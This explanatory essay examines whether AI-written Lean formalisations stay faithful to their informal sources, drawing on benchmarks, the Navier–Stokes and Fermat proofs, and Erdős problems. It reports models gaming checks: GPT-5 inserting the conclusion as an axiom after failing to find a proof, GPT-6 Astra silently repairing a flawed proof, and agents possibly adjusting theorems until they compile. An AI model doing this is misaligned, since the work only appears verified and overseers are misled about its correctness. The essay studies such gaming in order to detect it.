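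Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations that compiled. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol review these rejections. The two reviewers found only 4 translation errors. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, and some to textbook statements that were false, ambiguous or missing context. Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, and the same procedure had missed about one in six of the errors that people found. But part of the result doesn't depend on any reviewer, because Lean proved the equivalence of nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

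Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from these two models. By the rough correction above, the judges had accepted about one in ten of the agent's unfaithful translations. If GPT-5.2 missed the newer models' errors at the same rate, fewer than 2 per cent of their compiling translations would be wrong. This estimate could easily be too low, because stronger models may make subtler mistakes. They may also have seen the textbooks in training.

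A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is asked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* used GPT-5.2 to check 92 translations for each of six types of error. The model found 91 per cent of the known errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. Its reports can help decide which translations a person should read first, but they are too unreliable to determine which ones are wrong.

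### Translators that restore the familiar version

People who use Lean to test a new claim need a translation of what they wrote, including any mistakes. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested seven systems that translate a theorem together with its proof. They made 2,637 small edits to problems from two collections, miniF2F and MATH-500. Each edit changed one number or symbol or deleted the justification of one step. Many of the edits introduced an error, which a faithful translation would reproduce so that Lean could expose it.

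When Gui and colleagues changed a number or symbol in the proof, most systems usually restored the original. Five of the seven kept the change in about 6 per cent of the outputs that clearly either kept it or restored the original. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems built for translating proofs, kept it in 42 and 26 per cent. One edited proof contained the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2².

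Edits to the theorem itself matter more for premise 4. On miniF2F, ProofBridge followed about 80 per cent of these edits, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed only 23 per cent. Someone whose claim differs from a well-known theorem in one condition could therefore receive a correct proof of the well-known theorem instead. The test was harsher than ordinary use, because the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles and an edited theorem may be false. If it is false, a system can produce a complete proof only by restoring the original.

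Gui and colleagues also paraphrased the problems without changing their meaning. On miniF2F, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly translated 17.2 to 22.5 per cent of the theorem-and-proof pairs, depending on the wording. ProofBridge did better than Gemini on the original wording but worse on all four paraphrases.

### What a wrong statement does to a benchmark score

Developers measure AI provers by how many problems they solve from a fixed set of formal statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 4,833 findings from automatic checkers run on 13 versions of five such benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in total, counting duplicates. Most findings are warnings, for example that the checker could not prove a divisor is nonzero, and many warnings are harmless.

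The checkers certified a fault mechanically for 398 findings, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these findings concern unproved axioms or placeholders in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from DeepSeek. Such faults can invalidate a test, because a prover can "solve" a problem by citing an axiom that asserts the answer, but they are not mistranslations.

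A false statement lowers a prover's score. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. It asks for a proof that N contains all of M and more. This is true, since b = 2 gives 1, which is not in M. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative result, so b² − 4b is 0 whenever b is at most 4, and the smallest number in N is 5. M contains 2, so the claim is false in Lean, where M contains all of N and more.

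*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested two provers on 20 problems with certified faults. Neither solved any, because all 20 statements were unprovable. After people corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other 2.

Formal statements that are weaker than intended raise provers' benchmark scores. When people repaired such statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, the provers' pass rates fell. A weak statement can also make a trivial proof look like a discovery. The system Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, but that version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

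The two effects can nearly cancel out in a prover's score. Suppose that bad translations make 5 out of 100 problems impossible and 5 trivial, and a prover solves the 5 trivial ones and 50 of the other 90. It scores 55 per cent overall and 55.6 per cent on the 90 sound problems, so the overall score is almost unaffected even though a tenth of the problems are broken.

Faulty formal statements are difficult to repair, even in a dedicated audit. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-audited miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly olympiad-style problems, and released two corrected versions. One problem was a multiple-choice question that asked for a possible solution, while the Lean statement included an additional one. Both statements were true and provable, but neither was a translation of the other. One corrected version now states the answer options in Lean. The checkers from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*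 still certified eight faults in each corrected version, including three counterexamples.

### Why there is no single error rate

Mohammad and Sheikh report that 19 per cent of an AI system's translations in a pilot study, using a sample from graduate-level analysis, had changed the meaning. This is weak evidence, because they give few details of the pilot and don't name the system. They also give the size of the dataset they built as 2,183 pairs of statements, but their breakdown adds up to 2,132. Their main subject is a method that they claim can certify that a translation is faithful.

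This figure is not comparable with the 30 per cent for the GPT-5.2 agent or the 398 certified faults, because each counts something different. Even within one experiment, the result depends on the denominator. The judges rejected 34 per cent of the agent's compiling translations, but 42 per cent of all 227 statements had no accepted translation. The certified faults are a minimum, since no automatic checker can detect a missing condition if the statement is still true and meaningful without it. Benchmark statements have also usually had some screening before publication, unlike a translator's raw output.

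The samples also limit the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues used textbook statements, and Gui and colleagues used competition and school problems. None of these studies measured how well the newest models translate research mathematics, where the concepts may not be in Mathlib and no standard wording exists.

### When the AI also writes the definitions

An error rate of 1 per cent is tolerable for a single theorem that a person will read anyway, but across 30,000 statements it would leave about 300 wrong. Whether those errors matter depends on how people use the statements.

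In September 2026, Anthropic published its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, following a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

Errors in the intermediate statements would not undermine the final theorem. The theorem mentions only natural numbers, addition and powers, and comparator confirmed that it matches the statement in Mathlib. If the agents had misdefined modular forms, the functions at the centre of Wiles's argument, either a later step would have failed or the argument would have worked with the wrong functions and still proved the right theorem.

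Kevin Buzzard compiled the code, ran the comparison tool, and had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a convenience tactic. These checks tested for cheating and for a mismatch in the final statement, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem has a valid proof, but someone who wants to use one of the intermediate theorems in other work has to check the definitions behind it. The agents' coordination platform stores a plain-language description of each statement to make it easier to find, but that description is another translation that Lean has not checked.

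Mathlib's human reviewers will not do this checking soon. The Next Web reports that the library has around 3,000 open submissions and does not accept AI reviews, and that the Fermat code is more than five times as long as Mathlib.

Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields, in 2005. In November 2026, Axiom Math announced that its agents had turned the work's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). Definitions are a large part of the result, and it has no famous final theorem to compare with a statement in Mathlib. Axiom's Ashvin Swaminathan describes it as "the substrate that agents can build upon", so an error in a basic definition could affect everything that later users build on it.

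Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, wants the definitions not to "fight with each other". Lean helps with this, since the agents have to prove the theorems that connect the definitions. But definitions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, an ideal in a ring is a set such as the multiples of 6 in the integers. An ideal is prime if it is not the whole ring and, whenever it contains a product, it contains at least one of the factors. If an agent omits the condition about the whole ring, the theorem that every nonzero ring has a prime ideal becomes trivial, because the whole ring counts as one.

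Another standard theorem would expose the mistake. The quotient of a ring by a prime ideal is always an integral domain, which by definition has more than one element. Dividing a ring by itself leaves only one element, so the theorem is false under the wrong definition. An agent that failed to prove it might correct the definition, or it might add the hypothesis that the ideal is not the whole ring, much as the GPT-5.2 agent edited its translations until they compiled. Every file would then pass, but "prime ideal" would still have the wrong meaning. So the thousands of proved theorems are good evidence for the definitions only if the agents did not adjust the theorems to fit.

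Mehta's article relies on Axiom for its account of the formalisation and describes no outside review of the definitions. An outsider could estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of the definitions with the original pages. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the reviewer could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the definitions were wrong. A library of 10,000 definitions could still contain almost 100 wrong ones, and a single theorem in algebraic geometry can depend on dozens of definitions.

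## Whether faithfulness to an informal claim can be proved

A random sample can show how often translations are wrong, but not that a particular one is right. Premise 4 would be much safer if each formal statement could come with a machine-checkable proof that it is faithful to the informal claim.

A proof needs exact definitions of everything it mentions. To prove that a Lean statement has the same meaning as an English sentence, one must first define what the sentence means, and that definition is already a formalisation. Anyone who doubted the translation could doubt the definition too. This difficulty does not arise when the original is also in a formal language, and logicians have for decades proved that translations between formal languages preserve meaning.

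### Encodings that logicians can prove correct

In *A Framework for Defining Logics* (1993), Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin described LF, a small dependent type theory for representing other logics. The user declares a type for each kind of expression and a constant for each way of building one. Here is a declaration for simple arithmetic terms:

```text
tm   : type
zero : tm
succ : tm → tm
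plus : tm → tm → tm
```

The expression 1 + 0 becomes `plus (succ zero) zero`. An adequacy theorem for this encoding establishes that every arithmetic expression corresponds to exactly one fully simplified LF term of type `tm`, and every such term to exactly one expression. The correspondence must also preserve substitution, so replacing a variable before encoding gives the same result as replacing it afterward.

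The proof is an induction in both directions. Each way of building an expression has a constant, so every expression has an encoding. Conversely, a simplified term of type `tm` without variables must begin with one of the three constants, so it encodes an expression. Omitting `plus` would leave some expressions without an encoding, and adding a fourth constant by mistake would create terms that encode no expression.

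Adequacy can fail in less obvious ways. LF represents "for every x" by a constant that takes a function from terms to formulas. The same idea goes wrong in Lean:

```lean
inductive Tm where
  | zero : Tm
  | succ : Tm → Tm

inductive Fm where
  | eq  : Tm → Tm → Fm
  | all : (Tm → Fm) → Fm

def exotic : Fm :=
  .all fun x => match x with
    | .zero   => .eq .zero .zero
    | .succ _ => .all fun y => .eq y y
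```

`exotic` should represent a formula that begins "for every x", but the rest is "0 = 0" when x is 0 and "for every y, y = y" when x is any other number. No formula behaves like this, because a formula keeps its shape whatever number replaces x. The Lean type `Fm` therefore contains terms that represent no formula. LF avoids this because its functions cannot test what their argument is.

Adequacy theorems prove that an encoding neither loses nor adds anything, which is what premise 4 asserts. But they apply only when a grammar defines the original language exactly, and nobody has such a grammar for the sentences in a journal article. Some researchers have proposed writing mathematics in a controlled language, a restricted English with fixed rules that a program can translate. One could prove an adequacy theorem for that program, but authors would still have to make sure that their controlled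 sentences expressed what they meant.

### Comparing two formal statements

If a trusted formal version already exists, one can try to prove a new version equivalent to it. This works well for definitions. Suppose one file defines an odd number as one of the form 2k + 1, and another defines it as one that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2. A proof that the two conditions agree for every natural number shows that either definition can replace the other.

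For complete theorems, equivalence can mean very little:

```lean
theorem any_two_theorems {p q : Prop} (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ↔ q :=
  ⟨fun _ => hq, fun _ => hp⟩
```

Lean can prove any two statements equivalent once both have been proved, whatever they are about. The extreme value theorem is therefore provably equivalent to the trivial version with swapped quantifiers. Equivalence is more informative when people prove it without first proving either statement, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis and Robin's inequality about divisors.

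Mohammad and Sheikh nevertheless define a formal statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. Under this definition, `1 + 1 = 2` is a faithful translation of the extreme value theorem, because any two provable statements are provably equivalent.

Mohammad and Sheikh's method for certifying faithfulness does not require a trusted formal version of the claim. An AI system writes probes, statements that should or should not follow from the informal claim, and translates them into Lean. A prover then tries for up to 30 seconds to derive each probe from the candidate translation of the claim. Mohammad and Sheikh prove that enough probes will almost certainly expose a mistranslation, assuming that each probe has some minimum chance of exposing it and that the prover never misses a proof.

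These assumptions conflict when the intended statement and the mistranslation are both theorems. A prover that never missed a proof would derive every provable probe from both, so no probe could distinguish them. The method can work only because a real prover is limited. In 30 seconds it may derive a probe from the intended statement but not from a weaker one. Mohammad and Sheikh report that the method found 89.6 per cent of the mistranslations in their benchmark, compared with 63.3 per cent for an AI judge, and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the faithful translations. The method can provide useful evidence of faithfulness but cannot certify it, and the probes are also machine translations, so they can contain the same mistake as the candidate.

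### Back-translation and imperfect judges

In back-translation, an AI system that has not seen the original text translates the Lean statement into English, and someone compares the result with the original. A difference is a good reason to look more closely, but agreement is weaker evidence because the back-translation may itself be wrong. For example, a system that mistakes `HasSum` for ordinary convergence may use it when translating into Lean and translate it back as "converges", so the English versions agree despite the error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, conclude that back-translation is the original problem in reverse.

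*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) accepts that every check is imperfect and studies how the errors accumulate. In its system, an AI model drafts a formalisation and revises it until it passes a set of checks or the system reaches a limit on revisions. The proof assistant performs some of the checks, and AI judges perform the others, such as whether each formal statement matches its source sentence and whether every claim in the source appears in the formalisation.

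One theorem bounds the effect of adding a check. Suppose the system returns a correct formalisation for 60 per cent of problems and an incorrect one that passes every check for another 20 per cent. The new check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct outputs and misses 30 per cent of the incorrect ones. If the model produces the same sequence of drafts as before, the theorem implies that the system will now return an incorrect formalisation that passes every check for between 6 and 23 per cent of problems. The share can rise above 20 per cent because the system revises a correct draft that the new check rejects, and a later, incorrect draft may pass.

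The theorem assumes that every formalisation either preserves the meaning of its source or does not, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which. Using the theorem requires the error rates of the checks, and measuring those requires knowing which formalisations are right. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that had written the drafts, to judge which formalisations were right.

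### A correct Lean proof of a badly argued theorem

None of these methods proves that a formal statement matches an informal one. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could guarantee this in general. Their argument has five steps:

1. "Autoformalisation" can mean finding a Lean proof of a given formal statement, with a written proof as a guide. It can also mean translating a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and arguments.
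2. Finding a Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct.
3. Anyone who wants to check the written proof therefore needs a faithful translation of the text.
4. A faithful translator has to recognise when an expression in the text is not well defined.
5. No program can do this for every text.

A small experiment supports step 2. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The deliberately wrong proof rests on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

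This example establishes step 2, but it also shows that a theorem can be true and have a valid Lean proof even though the written proof is wrong. Premise 4 is about the theorem's statement. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separates translating statements from translating proofs, and treats faithfulness as the hard part of translating statements. A reader needs a correct written proof to learn from it or reuse one of its steps, but not just to find out whether the polynomial can be negative.

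### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The main example is much larger and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found a way to make a fluid's speed grow without bound in finite time. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified the result in 17 hours.

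Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean code and described two mismatches. One is in Lemma 8.6, which reconstructs a function from its derivative in a fixed direction. In the paper, bounding the first m derivatives of the answer requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker.

The paper's version nevertheless looks correct. The argument splits the input into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of integers. Reconstructing the function multiplies each wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, while the four extra derivatives supply a factor of (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. The resulting terms, of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, have a finite sum over all pairs of integers. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that requires one more power of decay, and therefore one more derivative. This makes no difference to the main theorem,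 because the functions have derivatives of every order.

The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions with the same starting conditions have the same velocity. The paper and the Lean code use different inequalities to bound a term that involves the pressure. The Lean bound contains an additional quantity that measures how quickly the velocity varies in space, but it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

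Both mismatches concern intermediate estimates and the route of the proof, not the statement of the final theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, which seems right. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 elsewhere cannot cite the Lean code for it.

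But they go too far when they say the process may offer no confidence in the written argument. A written proof that guided a successful formalisation is more likely to be right than one nobody has formalised. How much more likely depends on how often AI systems silently repair the proofs they translate, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial.

For premise 4, readers need to compare the final Lean statement with the official problem. The documentation for OpenAI's Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, summarises the result for unbounded space by saying that, for some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. Read literally, this summary is trivially true, because a fluid that fills infinite space and starts out moving at the same speed everywhere already has infinite kinetic energy, so no solution has bounded energy.

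The official problem excludes such cases by requiring the starting flow and the force to fade rapidly at large distances. OpenAI says its theorem matches a statement in the official problem that includes these conditions, and its fluid starts from rest, so the summary probably omits them. A careful reader would still check the Lean statement for the condition on the force. The documentation explains how to run Comparator, but a person has to compare the challenge file with the official text. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes this comparison as the crucial part of the verification that humans still have to do.

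In January 2026, users of Lean's forum discussed a claimed solution based on an earlier Lean version of the problem. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, Tomas Skrivan thought the statement was wrong, and noted that it gave each solution a time T that was a real number. That makes T finite, whereas the official problem is about solutions that last forever. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a wrongly coded statement was a likelier problem than a bug in Lean, but presumed that somebody had carefully checked OpenAI's statement by then.

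### Questions above every level of the hierarchy

The last two steps of the argument by Bastounis and colleagues are about computability. Alan Turing showed that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it ever halts.

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks undecidable questions by how many alternations of "there exists" and "for every" it takes to state them, in front of a condition that a program can check. Whether a program halts is a level 1 question, because halting means that there exists a number of steps after which the program has stopped. Whether a program runs forever on some input is a level 2 question, because it means that there exists an input such that, for every number of steps, the program is still running. A machine that could answer every level 1 question still could not answer every level 2 question, and the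 same holds between each higher level and the next.

Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that takes a polynomial p from a long list and defines n as the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The statement is elementary, but it makes sense only if n exists. Whether n exists is a level 2 question, since it asks whether there is an n such that p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) is nonzero for every choice of natural numbers x₁ to xₖ.

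They prove that with nine or more x's, this question is as hard as any at level 2. The proof uses the theorem that polynomial equations can express whether a program halts, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem. Adding more layers to the definition of n gives, for each higher level, a question as hard as any at that level. A translator that could answer all these questions would have to solve a problem above every level of the hierarchy.

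A translator cannot avoid the problem by trying versions until Lean accepts one. For the polynomial x + y − n, the equation always has a solution, since x = n and y = 0 works, so the textbook's n does not exist. Lean accepts a translation anyway, as this simplified version of their example shows:

```lean
noncomputable def leastN : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / ((leastN : ℚ) + 1)

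theorem expand_square :
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

`sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or the junk value 0 if the set is empty. So `leastN` is 0 and r is 1, and the theorem is about a number that the textbook never defined.

The mathematics appears sound, but it does not show that faithful translation is impossible. The textbook's definition has only one meaning, although Bastounis and colleagues call the question of whether n exists an ambiguity. The uncertainty is about whether anything satisfies the definition. A translator can add the hypothesis that such an n exists, which preserves the meaning without settling the question. This step is mechanical and requires no knowledge of the polynomial. For x + y − n, the resulting theorem is vacuous, which reflects the fault in the text.

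The conclusion follows only because Bastounis and colleagues require a translator to always produce either a faithful translation or a verdict that the statement cannot be translated, and because they count a text whose n does not exist as untranslatable. Translating a text then includes finding out whether its assumptions are true. The result does not cover a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know."

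The result is also about the worst case. No program can handle every polynomial on an infinite list, but that doesn't make any particular textbook hard to translate. The halting problem is undecidable too, yet engineers regularly prove that particular programs halt. An author who defines n usually has a proof that it exists, and the translator can translate that proof. If not, a referee should ask for one. The referee would face the same hard question as the machine, so the result gives no reason to prefer peer review to Lean.

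The translation failures that Bastounis and colleagues report from practice have more ordinary causes. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Jack McCarthy looked at one book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results Meta's system had proved in the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. Lean users found these problems quickly by reading the code, which did not require them to answer an undecidable question.

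### What a text says and what its author meant

A translation can also be faithful to a text but not to what its author intended. The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Under statements A and B, a flow without an outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some flow breaks down when a smooth outside force may act on it. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, but such a proof would leave open whether a flow can break down without a force.

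A proof of either C or D, which allow a force, meets the terms of the official text, because both are in it. The Next Web's reporter writes in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that the published material narrows the claim in ways the announcement had not. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official text, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", so he evidently thinks a proof with a force counts.

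The AI system Aristotle proved an easy version of Paul Erdős's Problem 124, but Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant. The problem is about whole numbers that are all at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtract 1 from each and add the reciprocals, which for these numbers gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, when this total is at least 1, every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

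The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, there is a short proof. List all the powers in increasing order and let x be any of them. For each chosen number d, the powers of d before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds for all the chosen numbers gives at least x − 1, because the values of 1/(d − 1) total at least 1. Each power is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones, so every natural number is such a sum.

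If 1 does not count as a power, the claim as worded is false. The numbers 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the condition on reciprocals, but all their powers are multiples of 3, and so are all sums of those powers. A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excludes this case by requiring that the chosen numbers have no common factor. With that condition the question is much harder, and they answered it for 3, 4 and 7. Two later papers by Erdős omit the condition. Aristotle's theorem is faithful to one reading of the later papers, but probably not to the question Erdős wanted answered.

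Problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The question is whether a + b can exceed n by more than a constant times log n, infinitely often, if a and b are both at least some fixed fraction of n. As worded, this has a trivial answer. If a = n, both products equal n! × b!, so the first divides the second for every b.

Users of the Erdős Problems website concluded that Erdős must have meant a and b to stay below n by a fixed fraction as well. A translation of the exact published wording would have been faithful to the text but mathematically worthless. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a Lean proof of the version with this added condition.

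Terence Tao, who has contributed to the website, warns that a small error in a formal statement can let an AI system prove a claim "on a technicality". For Problems 124 and 728, the technicality was already in the published wording. People recognised it because the proof was too easy and they assumed Erdős would not have posed a question with such a simple answer. That assumption is usually reasonable, but Erdős posed hundreds of problems and may sometimes have overlooked an easy solution.

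## Checking arguments made in ordinary language

Mathematicians may disagree about what Erdős meant, but they agree on what a sum or a power is, and Mathlib defines both. It has no definitions for refunds or boarding passes. An AI system that checks an everyday argument in Lean therefore has to invent the vocabulary and the axioms as well as the proof. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose types and predicates, such as `Refund p` for "p is entitled to a refund".
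2. Translate each premise into an axiom.
3. Translate the conclusion into the statement of a theorem.
4. Try to prove the statement or its negation.
5. Report "true" for a proof of the statement, "false" for a proof of its negation, and "uncertain" if neither attempt succeeds.

*LINC*, a 2023 system, used a language model to translate an argument into formal logic and a separate theorem prover to find the proof. Newer models can do both steps in one pass.

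### A refund policy in Lean

Suppose an airline's refund policy has three clauses:

1. Standard tickets are refundable.
2. Discount tickets are not refundable unless the passenger is ill.
3. A passenger with a doctor's certificate counts as ill.

Ana has a discount ticket and a doctor's certificate. Here is one way to show that she is entitled to a refund:

```lean
axiom Passenger : Type
axiom ana : Passenger
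axiom Standard : Passenger → Prop
axiom Discount : Passenger → Prop
axiom Certificate : Passenger → Prop
axiom Ill : Passenger → Prop
axiom Refund : Passenger → Prop

axiom clause1 : ∀ p, Standard p → Refund p
axiom clause2 : ∀ p, Discount p → (Refund p ↔ Ill p)
axiom clause3 : ∀ p, Certificate p → Ill p

axiom fact1 : Discount ana
axiom fact2 : Certificate ana

theorem ana_refund : Refund ana :=
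  (clause2 ana fact1).mpr (clause3 ana fact2)
```

In this version, a passenger with a discount ticket is entitled to a refund if and only if the passenger is ill. Clause 3 makes Ana ill, so the verdict is "true". Now suppose the translator overlooks the exception in clause 2:

```lean
axiom clause2 : ∀ p, Discount p → ¬Refund p

theorem ana_no_refund : ¬Refund ana :=
  clause2 ana fact1
```

If this clause replaces the original, the axioms are still consistent and the proof is still valid, but the verdict is "false". The command `#print axioms` is less useful here than in mathematics, where an unfamiliar name in its output is a warning. Here every clause is an added axiom, so `clause2` appears in the output whether or not its translation is right.

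A strictly literal translator might write `Discount p → ¬Ill p → ¬Refund p`, because clause 2 does not explicitly entitle ill passengers to anything. Neither verdict then follows for Ana, so the answer is "uncertain". *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model may choose one reading of an ambiguous requirement without flagging the ambiguity. The checker in *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading. If the checker admitted both readings of "unless", it could certify two translations that give different answers for Ana.

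The choice of types matters too. Suppose Ben has one standard ticket and one discount ticket. Under the first set of axioms, clause 1 entitles him to a refund, and clause 2 then implies that he is ill. Applying the predicates to tickets instead of passengers would prevent this inference.

One extra axiom can also decide a case. If Ana has a letter from a nurse but no doctor's certificate, the policy does not settle whether she counts as ill, so the verdict should be "uncertain". Adding the axiom "a nurse's letter is proof of illness" changes it to "true", and adding "only a doctor's certificate is proof of illness" changes it to "false". Both axioms sound like common sense, and only the airline can decide which one applies.

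### Whether models add the axioms they need

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this freedom. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, 203 problems from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, each with a few premises and a conclusion to assess. They counted a translation error as gaming if it allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have, regardless of intent.

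In most of the tests, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In some runs it could choose the verdict, while in others it had to prove an assigned verdict or report failure, and each problem was run with both verdicts. A third version of the prompt also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of an honest failure.

Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in these tests. When the models were free to choose a verdict, they answered "uncertain" in 27 to 43 per cent of cases, and 94 to 98 per cent of their "true" and "false" verdicts were right. When told to prove a particular verdict, they reported failure in 40 to 76 per cent of cases.

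To look for unfaithful translations, they flagged wrong verdicts and problems for which a model had proved both the conclusion and its negation, then had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the flagged translations. It classified 29 of 124 wrong verdicts as based on unfaithful translations. The share was 35 per cent with the hint and 16 per cent without it, so the hint may have encouraged some gaming, but the numbers are small.

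The other 95 wrong verdicts are puzzling, because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer. Some of the problems may be faulty. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises, from which both verdicts follow, and one with a wrong answer key. The judge may also have missed some errors, since a manual check of 50 cases from across the study found six that it had missed.

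Kim and colleagues also split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then received them back with instructions to supply a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these cases, and in 59 the added axiom was the conclusion itself. These runs tended to need more attempts, which suggests that GPT-5 added axioms after failing to find a proof.

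A program can easily catch this kind of gaming by comparing the axioms before and after, much as Comparator does for mathematical statements. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs, but it made errors in the first stage that no such comparison can detect. One problem had a premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both as the same formula, and the judge missed the error, even though the model's written reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the proof trivial.

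GPT-5 kept the two statements distinct, failed to connect them, and added the conclusion as an axiom. But it returned "uncertain", so an invented axiom did not always lead to a false claim of success.

### Checking each step of a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, treats each step in an arithmetic problem as an operation with a type. The system in Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, translates each step into logic. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. Its developers describe it in An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. All the results in this table come from the developers:

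| System | Who writes the rules | What is checked | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chain-of-thought (Perrier) | Perrier wrote a fixed set for arithmetic | Types and units match, and the operations connect the given numbers to the answer | 91.6% of runs that passed the strict test had the right answer |
| VeriCoT (Feng and colleagues) | A language model, separately for each argument | Each step follows from the premises and earlier steps | 84–94% of arguments that passed had the right answer |
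| Automated Reasoning checks (An and colleagues) | A language model translates the policy, and the company's experts can correct it | The chatbot's answer follows from the policy | 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals |

Perrier reports that a looser version of the test raised GPT-5's accuracy on 199 school arithmetic problems from 19.6 to 69.8 per cent. But in the baseline the model had to answer without showing any steps, so the gain is partly due to writing them out. The published table also adds up to 1,200 runs, although three samples for each of 199 questions would make 597.

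Type checks on arithmetic can also miss mistakes. In one of Perrier's examples, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single fruit, for a total of 6 × 20 + 67 = 187. All three numbers have the unit "count", so a program that computed 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 would also pass the unit check.

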